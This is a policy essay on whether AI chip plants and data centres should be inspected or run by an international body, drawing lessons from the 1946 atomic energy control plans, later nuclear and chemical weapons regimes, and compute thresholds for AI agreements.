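# Which AI chip and compute facilities should be run internationally, and which only inspected

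## What it means to operate a facility rather than inspect it

International control of AI compute would mean governing advanced artificial intelligence through the facilities that make and house its computing power, or "compute". States could leave those facilities in national or private hands and send in inspectors, or they could put some of them under an international operator. Suppose two data centres each have 100,000 AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large models. The company that owns the first runs it as it likes within agreed limits and lets foreign inspectors read the logs of the chips' activity once a month. At the second, an international body appoints the manager and must approve every large job before it starts. If the first company breaks the limits with a three-week job, the inspectors may learn of it only after the job has ended and someone has copied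 the finished model elsewhere. At the second data centre, the forbidden job should never start unless the manager is corrupt or the host government seizes the building.

Inspection means a national or private operator runs the facility while outsiders check its declarations, records, equipment and output. International operational control means an international body manages the facility or appoints its managers, and decides what the facility makes, for whom and when, whether or not it owns the facility. Operational control requires much more of the host state than inspection does and concentrates power among a few people, so a government would want a specific reason to accept it at a particular facility.

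### Six degrees of control

Several arrangements are possible between a company only filing reports and an international body owning the facility. The table lists them from least to most international control, for a single large job at a data centre.

| Degree | Who decides what runs | What the international body knows | Who can stop the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | The operator | What the operator declares | The operator or its government |
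| Licensing | The operator, once it has a licence | The application, plus any declarations the licence calls for | The licensing authority, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |
| Inspection | The operator | What inspectors find on their visits and in the records | The operator or its government, perhaps under pressure from other states |
| Resident supervision | The operator | What staff on site see every day | The operator, and the resident staff if they hold a veto |
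| Management | The international manager | Whatever the management knows | The manager |
| Ownership | The owner, if it also appoints the manager | Whatever it asks the manager to tell it | The owner, by instructing or replacing the manager |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider, the company that rents out the chips, confirms that the notice exists before giving the developer access to a large cluster. The authorities therefore don't have to rely on the developer alone to ensure that a notice is filed, but the provider has no way in this scheme to tell whether the notice is true.

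Licensing adds the power to refuse. The clearest current example is a national system, US licensing of AI chip exports. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, retelling a TechCrunch report from before the rule came out, described a plan to extend licensing to chips bound for data centres in any country, if those data centres could sell computing time to companies from China or other embargoed states. The threshold was 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of computing power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Existing operators above it would have 90 days to get a licence. A licensing office like this has the most control before the chips ship. Afterwards it depends on what the exporter and the data centre tell it about their customers.

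Inspection lets outsiders check a facility for themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. It splits the work between a "prover", who tries to show that it is keeping the agreement, and a "verifier", who weighs the evidence. The verifier can report a problem but usually cannot switch anything off. The details that would demonstrate compliance may also be the ones the prover most wants to keep secret. One remedy in both documents is a neutral data centre that the parties build or verify together and use for confidential checks. Such a site would be a joint facility, but its purpose would be to help states inspect the much larger ones they still run themselves.

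Resident inspectors are stationed at a facility instead of visiting it periodically, but they don't run it. Federal inspectors in American slaughterhouses are present while the plant is slaughtering and can halt the line, but the company still decides how many cattle to buy and who gets the beef. Similarly, a resident inspector at a data centre could block a job that the operator proposes but couldn't propose a different one.

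An international body moves from inspecting a facility to operating it when it takes over management. It schedules the jobs and hires the people who control access, so it knows about each job before it runs. It also has to decide between competing users, which inspectors never do. If a hospital consortium in one member state and a software company in another both want the whole cluster in March, the manager has to choose, and the one it turns down will suspect that the decision was political.

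Ownership belongs at the top of the list only when the owner exercises its powers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body with national governments among its members, owns the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, while CSC, a Finnish computing centre, operates it. An owner in that position can set terms, expand the machine or close it, but CSC's staff start the jobs. An international body that owned a data centre but left a national company to run it could have less day-to-day control than a resident inspector with a veto.

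Harack and colleagues suggest that a jointly run facility can be easier to verify than national facilities under inspection. They rate agreements to pool AI resources toward a common goal as verifiable today, because a joint institution gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which handled goods close to the core of state security and prosperity. They rate agreements to regulate the computations inside one another's data centres as unverifiable today, and probably verifiable after five years of serious effort. This is a reason to operate some facilities jointly, but it applies only to what is in the pool. Members would still need inspectors or spies to learn about a secret data centre in another country.

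### From lithography machine to data centre

The facilities an agreement might cover form a chain, and what a body gains by controlling a stage depends on which stage it is.

The chain starts with lithography machines, which project a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. Its engineers also install and service them, so ASML has a good idea of where they are.

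A chip plant, or fab, uses those machines to build circuits on the wafer layer by layer, over months. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Its plants also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so anyone who took over a leading fab would also take over part of the consumer electronics trade.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from different plants, where memory companies stack thin memory chips and connect them vertically so that data can reach the processor fast enough. Without HBM, a modern AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

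In advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a common base and connects them with very fine wiring. This produces an accelerator, a working AI chip. This stage is convenient for inspectors because the product is now a finished object with a serial number.

Server makers then fit accelerators onto boards, often eight to a machine, and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. More companies can do this than can do any of the earlier steps.

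Data centres supply the electricity, the cooling and the network that lets thousands of accelerators work on one job. Developers train and run their largest models there, so an outside body could judge how the chips are used. Earlier in the supply chain, it can judge only the number and type of chips and who gets them.

Control over which kind of chip is made can still have large effects. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in training frontier models, enforced through the hardware. Two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would stop producing chips capable of training new frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of little practical use for training.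 Holliday and Fithian rely on the near-monopolies in the supply chain to make this enforceable. States could pursue such a plan by putting international managers in charge of production, or by banning training-capable chips and inspecting the fabs, which would leave the fabs' owners free to decide everything else.

### Why compute attracts control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute useful for governing AI. Compute is detectable because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because chips are physical goods that a supplier can withhold. It is quantifiable because the size of a job can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Its supply is also concentrated, with a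 handful of companies dominating chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

Detectability and quantifiability mostly help an inspector, who needs to find the chips and count them. Excludability and concentration would matter more to an international operator, because a customer it refused would have few other places to go.

Operating or inspecting facilities is useful mainly because developers need compute, and so far they have needed more of it every year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which comes to twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million.

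It is easier to verify how much computing power a cluster has than what it was used for. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which seems fair for a cluster's capacity. But Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet reliably establish how other states use their clusters. An inspector can count 100,000 chips in an afternoon by checking paperwork and walking through the halls, and still have little idea whether they were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

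Control of compute also leaves out algorithms, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which are information that people can easily copy. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall weights once they leave a provider's control. International managers with perfect control of a data centre could stop its staff from training a dangerous model there, but they could not stop a thief from running an already stolen model elsewhere.

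Better algorithms gradually weaken limits on compute. They let a developer get the same capability from fewer chips, so a limit that is tight this year may be loose in three years. Sastry and colleagues add that some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may never need much compute at all. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, an international body that ran only the giant sites would miss the training done at smaller ones.

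### The position in late 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no international body inspects or runs a chip plant or an AI data centre to hold states or companies to a limit on AI. Current efforts consist of national export controls, voluntary promises by companies, and talks between the two leading powers.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, remains the most advanced that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were ordering few of them while China builds its own supply chain. The United States makes these decisions about China, which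 has no say in them and no inspector in the process.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team tests whether that monitoring works, an outside auditor tests it again, and a committee of the company's board receives the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories set up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. On the scale above, the accord is less than international reporting, because it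 covers the behaviour of models and the findings go to the company's own directors.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. By 26 September they had agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which schedule the next exchange for November or earlier and say its purpose is to share views on risks and benefits. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), published before the two presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, reported that the dialogue there would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

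Little of that is visible in the outcome. The presidents met on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent said the two men had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in Shenzhen. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

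Other governments have called for more. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, urged UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, the home of EUV lithography, among the signatories. It lists the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, among the countries that did not sign, along with the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international operator on American soil very unlikely for now.

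### The decision, facility by facility

A government that wanted an agreement would have to decide, for each facility, whether reports and licences are enough, whether inspectors should visit or stay on site, or whether an international manager should take over. The facilities would be a lithography factory, a dozen fabs and memory plants, some packaging lines and several hundred data centres.

Officials worked through a similar list for atomic energy in 1946, and their tests are the natural starting point. To apply them to AI, a government first needs to determine how much compute, held for how long, would let a state do what the agreement forbids. It can then measure how far control of each stage in the supply chain would limit the later stages, and ask whether inspectors there would detect cheating early enough for other states to react. If they would not, the government has to choose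 a form of international operation and find out how it could go wrong before handing over control.

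## How nuclear facilities were sorted in 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how countries could use atomic energy without building bombs. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, needed a proposal for the commission. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee on the subject, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, gave it technical advice. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Its plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March and divided the atomic industry into activities that countries could keep and activities that only an international body should carry out.

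There are two routes to bomb material, and both start with uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear explosion, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't. The first route uses an enrichment plant, called an "isotope separation plant" in 1946, to concentrate the uranium-235. The second uses a reactor to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, then a chemical extraction plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Power stations can run on the same materials, so a country that wants electricity needs most of the same facilities as one that wants bombs, much as a cluster of AI chips can train either a permitted model or a forbidden one.

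### The case against relying on inspectors

The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would work. They unanimously concluded that none would as long as countries ran their own plants for making bomb material and had only promised not to misuse them. They still wanted inspectors, but with much less to inspect.

Part of the difficulty was that a reactor makes the same plutonium whether the government wants electricity or bombs. An inspector has to judge what the government will do with the plutonium later, and he can't learn that from anything in the building. The consultants also thought no outside check at a single stage would be reliable enough by itself, so every stage from the ore to the weapon needed some kind of control.

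The consultants also expected inspectors to fall behind. An inspector can't look for a process he has never heard of, and a government that discovers a new one has a strong reason to hide it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that the control body should itself prospect for uranium, design reactors and run plants. Its staff would then know as much as the people they were checking. Good scientists would also be more willing to join, since few would want a career of auditing other people's work for signs of bad faith.

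Inspection would also have required a discouragingly large staff. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, question employees of every rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

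The consultants worried most about rivalry. If every country may run enrichment plants, each has to consider that a neighbour might be about to misuse one, and that fear gives it a reason to start a secret programme. Sending more inspectors doesn't remove the fear, because the neighbour still has the plant. The consultants thought an international operator would remove it, which is plausible only if governments trust the operator more than they trust each other.

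### What made an activity dangerous

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classifies an activity as dangerous if it solves any one of the three main problems of making an atomic weapon: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning those materials into a weapon. A uranium mine counts, even though its owner would also need several large plants and a weapons workshop. A plant also counts if it could solve one of the problems after "subtle alterations", so a reactor that its operators could switch to making bomb material with minor changes falls in the same category as one that already makes it.

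The consultants reserved "safe" for activities that, with only a little supervision, physically could not contribute to a weapon, whatever the operators intended. They also exempted amounts of material and rates of production that were small compared with what a weapon needs.

This gave them four kinds of dangerous activity:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium (a metal that reactors can convert into another bomb material)
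- enriching uranium-235 by any known method
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The consultants put radioactive tracers for medicine and science on the safe side, along with small research reactors using "denatured" fuel, which its producer has deliberately made unfit for bombs. They also counted power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts as safe if they ran on denatured fuel, but called this case more marginal. A government that seized the fuel from one such reactor would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought this might take two or three years, which would give other countries plenty of time to respond.

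The safe reactors needed fuel that only the dangerous plants could make. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of the world's atomic power would be under an international monopoly. They decided against internationalising the other half because they expected a total monopoly to be hard to live under, to produce some of the same deceit and suspicion as inspection, and to cut the international staff off from outside experts. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as the technology changed, and thought an agency would deserve confidence only if it could redraw that line.

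### Possession as the alarm

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* listed six requirements for any plan. The plan had to make enforcement manageable, give clear danger signals early enough for other countries to act, and leave each country relatively secure if the plan collapsed. It also had to promote useful applications as well as suppress weapons, adapt to new dangers, and reduce rivalry between nations.

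An international monopoly's biggest advantage over inspection is that it gives clearer danger signals. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to show that the ore is going into a bomb. When only the international body may mine, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, and nobody has to wait for proof of what its owner intends. The consultants called this a "red light". Interference with one of the international body's own plants would be an equally clear signal.

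The same would be true of compute. If only an international body could run clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips, any national cluster of that size would be a violation. Inspectors would still have to find it, but they wouldn't have to establish what the chips were computing. Every honest company with a cluster above the limit would have to hand it over or break it up. That would be a much larger sacrifice than in 1946, when atomic power stations didn't exist yet, because the industry already has hundreds of big data centres.

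### The UN Commission's findings, plant by plant

Representatives of twelve countries worked on the same problem in the UN Atomic Energy Commission from June to December. The Soviet representative took no part in discussing the draft of its first report, the *Report to the Security Council* (1946). The members went through the industry stage by stage and asked which safeguards would prevent a government or a thief from diverting material, rather than drawing a single line between safe and dangerous.

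The Commission had five forms of control to choose from: accounting for materials, inspection, supervision, management and licensing. Supervisors could impose conditions on a plant's managers, such as stopping production so that all the material could be counted. The Commission noted that inspection merges into supervision as it becomes stricter, and that supervision merges into management in the same way.

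| Facility | UN Commission, December 1946 | Main grounds | Acheson-Lilienthal consultants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared mines and mills | Inspection, with guards, full access and independent weighing and testing | It takes many tons of ore to make a few pounds of nuclear fuel | Dangerous |
| Refineries, chemical and metallurgical plants | Inspection, plus the right to order a shutdown for cleaning and counting | A dangerous theft would still run to tons; good yearly accounts are accurate to about 1% | Dangerous |
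| Isotope separation (enrichment) plants | International management | Unreliable material balance; "inherent danger" | Dangerous |
| Small research reactors | Licensing and periodic inspection | Too little fuel to matter militarily, unless the total in an area is large | Safe with denatured fuel |
| Other reactors | Licensing and inspection, supervision or management, depending on size, design, fuel content and output | Some can produce large amounts of plutonium | Dangerous if they make plutonium; marginally safe with denatured fuel |
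| Chemical extraction plants, except those serving small research reactors | International management | Thieves could pass off stolen plutonium as normal losses; "inherent danger" | Dangerous |
| High-grade or pure fuel in preparation, storage or transit | International management | A government could put it in a weapon within days | Dangerous unless denatured |

The Commission also wanted close supervision of the design and construction of reactors of every size. Otherwise a builder could install a hidden way of removing the uranium slugs that served as fuel. Operators could also hide extra uranium in or around the reactor, where it would absorb stray neutrons and turn into unrecorded plutonium. Between the reactor and the extraction plant, the used slugs' radioactivity gave some protection against theft. A thief would need a conspicuously heavy container to carry them and would probably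 die without one.

The strictest controls were all in the middle of the chain, where plants made or handled material that was nearly ready for a bomb. The Commission thought it was almost impossible for inspectors to find a secret bomb workshop at the end of the chain, so the system had to stop anyone from accumulating the fuel.

### The two reasons for international management

A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it or stays inside. If 100 kilograms went in, 90 came out and 8 are still in the pipes, 2 kilograms are missing, and the inspector has to decide whether someone stole them or the scales are slightly off. Good managers at some refineries could keep this uncertainty to about 1% of a year's intake. Over a single month it could be several times as large, so the Commission wanted inspectors to be able to stop the plant and have it cleaned out.

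Material was much harder to account for at enrichment plants, which held a large amount of uranium at many different concentrations. The measuring methods of the day could not track the uranium-235 through them. At extraction plants, nobody knew exactly how much plutonium the slugs contained when they arrived, and the chemical treatment lost some of it. An inspector reading the accounts would have had trouble telling a theft from an ordinary loss. An international manager would have had the same bad measurements, but would also have controlled who could handle the material and how it moved.

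The second reason was the "inherent danger" of these operations. The UN Atomic Energy Commission said it would insist on international management of both kinds of plant even if the material balance became much better. It didn't define the phrase, but it probably had in mind how soon stolen material could be used in a weapon. Suppose a refinery and an enrichment plant each take in 300 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and the accounts at each have an error of 1%. At either plant, the error could hide the theft of about 21 kilograms of uranium-235. At the refinery, this would be spread through 3 tonnes of uranium, and the thief would need an enrichment plant to use it. At the enrichment plant, it could already be concentrated. Inspectors who noticed the theft after a month would probably be in time at the refinery, but might be several weeks late at the enrichment plant.

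On this reading, "inherent danger" refers to warning time, the interval between detecting a violation and the violator getting the forbidden result. A government can estimate this interval. The phrase "inherent danger" is too loose to be a test, because an official could apply it to almost any facility they wanted to internationalise, and no improvement in inspection could prove them wrong.

The Commission applied military significance more precisely. It exempted small research reactors because they could not produce nuclear fuel fast enough to matter militarily. But it considered the total in a country as well as each reactor, since several small reactors together could be as dangerous as a large one. An agreement on compute that exempted data centres below some size would also need to consider each country's total, or a government could evade it by building many small ones.

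### The disagreement over mines

The consultants wanted the international body to own and run the world's uranium mines. The Commission accepted inspection instead, finding that international ownership of mines and unmined ore need not be mandatory.

American policy had already moved in that direction by the time the Commission met. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the change to Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium. A mining executive warned Baruch that international administrators would upset wages and have great trouble managing staff of many nationalities. John Hancock, also on the team, pointed out that some mines produced uranium only as a by-product of metals on which a country's economy depended.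 Baruch settled for giving the international body "dominion" over raw materials, a word that left open who would run the mines.

The Commission also had a decent technical argument. Companies and governments already knew how to guard mines, including precious-metal mines where even small thefts matter, and a few stolen sacks of uranium ore would be of little use to anyone. But the consultants had wanted the monopoly mostly for the warning it would provide, and inspection would not provide the same warning. The Commission's scheme allowed national uranium mines, so other countries could learn nothing about a government's plans from finding a mine it had declared.

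Later discoveries make the consultants' version look impractical, and suggest that a material can be essential even when nobody can control its supply. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was right that nobody could make nuclear explosives on a useful scale without uranium, but the consultants also believed that rich sources occurred in relatively few places. Wu notes that in the following years prospectors found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. An international body would have had to keep taking over new mines in new countries, including countries that did not want to join.

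The Commission changed the sorting in its second report, in September 1947. Its members now held that security was impossible if nations or individuals owned uranium and thorium, nuclear fuels or dangerous facilities. The international agency would own them in trust for all the member states, under close limits set by treaty. According to Wu, the report's proposals on dangerous activities covered refining as well as enrichment, reactors and fuel stocks. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists passages on international management of chemical and metallurgical plants in the second report, so refineries seem to have moved from inspection to management within nine months. One possible reason is that the first report had found a secret refinery harder to detect than a secret mine, reactor or enrichment plant. If national refineries were illegal,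 inspectors who found one would at least not have to argue about its purpose.

### Denatured fuel

The consultants could leave so much in national hands only because they believed producers could denature uranium-235 and plutonium by mixing in something that made them useless for bombs but still good for reactors. Removing the denaturant would take skilled engineers and a complicated plant, though not one as large as the wartime plants. The consultants warned that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable in weapons.

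Others were more doubtful about denaturing from the start. Baruch told the UN Commission that the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure. The Commission would permit national activities based on denaturing only if the process proved feasible. Wu found that nobody had demonstrated it in practice 25 years later, and used it as an example of a technical forecast that diplomats would have been wrong to rely on.

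Denaturing partly works for uranium. Ordinary power-station fuel is uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238, usually to between 3% and 5%, and nobody can make it explode. But a country with its own enrichment plant can remove the uranium-238, and enriching uranium to 5% takes more than half the work of reaching weapons grade. Denaturing works badly for plutonium. The natural denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. In 1977 the US government disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a device made with such "reactor-grade" plutonium.

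Without denaturing, many of the reactors the consultants called safe would have counted as dangerous under their own definition, and the international monopoly would have been far larger than they thought people would tolerate. The inference-only chips that Holliday and Fithian propose would have a similar role in an agreement on compute. Governments should want to see engineers try and fail to train a large model on these chips before leaving the plants and data centres that use them under national control.

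### Enrichment under national control

Negotiations on the American plan collapsed, and countries then built their own enrichment plants. Since 1970 the main agreement has been the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which includes enriching uranium. The consultants had unanimously called a very similar arrangement hopeless.

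Inspection of enrichment plants has gone better than the 1946 consultants expected in one important respect. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all had enrichment plants under IAEA inspection, and no country is publicly known to have made a bomb from uranium secretly diverted from a declared, inspected enrichment plant. The IAEA also manages with a few hundred inspectors for the whole world, about as many as the 1946 estimate called for at one plant. Measurement is much better now, although errors at large plants are still a problem. The IAEA also learned to inspect enrichment plants without running any. Wu remarked in 1972 that its inspectors were professional inspectors, not the researchers the consultants had imagined.

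The IAEA's worst failures have involved secret plants. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been building electromagnetic separators, a 1940s technology that most Western experts considered obsolete. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly to check declared material. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed another, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. The consultants thought enrichment plants would probably always be enormous and use a huge amount of electricity, as the American ones did in 1946, but they added that this was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuge plants are small enough to hide underground and need comparatively little power.

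An international operator at the declared plants wouldn't have found these places either. But if no country could legally enrich uranium, Natanz would have been a violation as soon as anyone confirmed what it was. Instead, Iran could say that it had a right to enrich and had only been late in reporting it, and governments spent the next two decades arguing over its intentions. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, at declared plants. The IAEA reported this promptly, but inspectors had no power to stop it. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the plants, the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of this material.

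The Commission's first reason has held up less well than its second. Inspectors became good enough at accounting to make secret theft from a declared plant unattractive, but they could do little about a government that openly built up the ability to make a bomb and left the last few steps for later. The consultants' arguments about rivalry and ambiguous intentions fit Iran's case well.

The record isn't a clean test of inspection, however. Few countries without nuclear weapons have had enrichment plants, partly because suppliers restricted the technology and sold fuel cheaply, and partly because the United States protected many of those that might have wanted a bomb. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises kept their enrichment plants largely outside inspection. Nobody has tried the arrangement the consultants feared, in which all the great powers have promised to give up the bomb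 and only inspection keeps them from racing to rebuild it.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a much bigger industry. It grades chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them, then sets rules for the facilities that make or use them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections.

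| Class | Example | What countries may do | When checks begin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with practically no peaceful use | Hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, for research, medicine or protection | Almost immediately; laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Produce and use it for permitted purposes | For most, declaration above 1 tonne a year and inspection above 10 tonnes; lower limits for a few more dangerous ones |
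| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Produce it commercially | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, possible inspection above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Produce them commercially | Declaration and possible inspection above 200 tonnes a year |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds are a more detailed version of the exemption for small research reactors. A plant that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare it but is not routinely inspected, while a whole country may possess no more than one tonne of sarin.

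No international body runs any of these facilities, even for Schedule 1. The drafters didn't need one, because they could ban nearly all production of nerve agents without hurting industry. The planners of 1946 couldn't ban enrichment, because they hoped to run power stations on the product. A government sorting AI facilities should therefore ask whether anyone needs a dangerous activity before designing an international body to run it.

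The Convention is also weak against undeclared activity. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks and plants, but OPCW investigators later found gaps in the declaration and concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

### Four tests for sorting a facility

The plans of 1946 and the agreements that followed suggest four tests, which a government can apply in order.

Sorting should start with how much a facility can hold or produce. A licence and occasional visits are enough if that amount, even when added to the amounts at similar facilities in the same country, is too small to change other countries' security. The UN Commission exempted small research reactors for this reason. For compute, the threshold would need to specify a number of chips and a length of time.

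The next test is whether controlling the facility would control supply. International managers at one stage of production can limit a country only if it can't buy the product elsewhere or secretly build its own plant. Uranium mining seemed to meet this condition in 1946, but within a few years it no longer did. A stage that has a single supplier today may also stop meeting it, so governments should repeat the test as competitors appear.

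Even a facility that passes both tests can stay in national hands if inspectors can detect a violation, and detect it early enough for other countries to act. The refineries in the Commission's first report met both conditions, because thefts big enough to matter would show up in the accounts and stolen uranium needed a lot more processing. Enrichment plants met neither condition in 1946. Today inspectors can detect violations at these plants fairly well, but other countries would still have little time to act.

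Finally, the international operator has to be safer than a national one under inspection. In 1946 the Commission mostly assumed that it would be. It took for granted that the agency's staff would be competent and loyal, and left for later the problem of a government seizing an international plant on its territory. Its second report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that no aggressor would gain a military advantage by seizing the ones within reach. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, whom Wu quotes, objected that international owners and managers would interfere in the internal life of states and end up making arbitrary decisions. A government today would have to compare the specific international body proposed, including its host country, staff and voting rules, with a national operator under the strictest inspection that states would accept. If the international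 body would be less safe, governments can still cap or ban the activity, as they did with nerve agents, or rely on inspectors and accept that they may get little warning.

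## Setting the amount of compute that matters

The sorting starts with the significant quantity of compute, which means enough chips running for long enough to do what an agreement forbids. This quantity can differ by a factor of thousands between AI agreements, because they can forbid very different things.

### What the agreement forbids

A well-known company might have a data centre with 30,000 H100s, while an unknown group has one server with eight.

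If the United States and China only want to avoid surprises, they might agree to warn each other before training an unusually large model. The compute threshold could be high, since each government mostly wants to hear about models that might overtake its own. Companies would have to report their largest jobs. Small servers and chip plants wouldn't matter, because both countries could go on making and using as many chips as they liked.

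US and EU rules have already set thresholds of this kind, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites two examples. A 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in its "systemic risk" class.

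A cap or halt on frontier development forbids the training run itself, whether or not anyone announces it. The compute threshold has to be lower, because a government that sets it too high may discover the mistake only after someone has trained a dangerous model. The company's data centre becomes one of the most important sites in the world. Chip plants also matter, because every new chip adds to the supply a violator could secretly gather.

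Other agreements might aim to keep advanced AI away from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should deny it to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, by tracking high-end chips, stopping smugglers and protecting model weights from theft. A terrorist group doesn't have to train a model if it can steal or download one, and a server with eight H100s can run many of the large models whose weights are public. Under such an agreement, the unknown group's server could be a serious violation. The company's data centre would hardly matter, provided the company checked its customers and guarded its weights.

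### Two yardsticks from arms control

No inspection system catches everything, so arms-control negotiators had to decide how much cheating they could tolerate. The usual American standard comes from Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

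Nitze's standard tolerates small violations. The 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each, so hiding ten more would have changed very little. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but would have been little use for shooting down American missiles.

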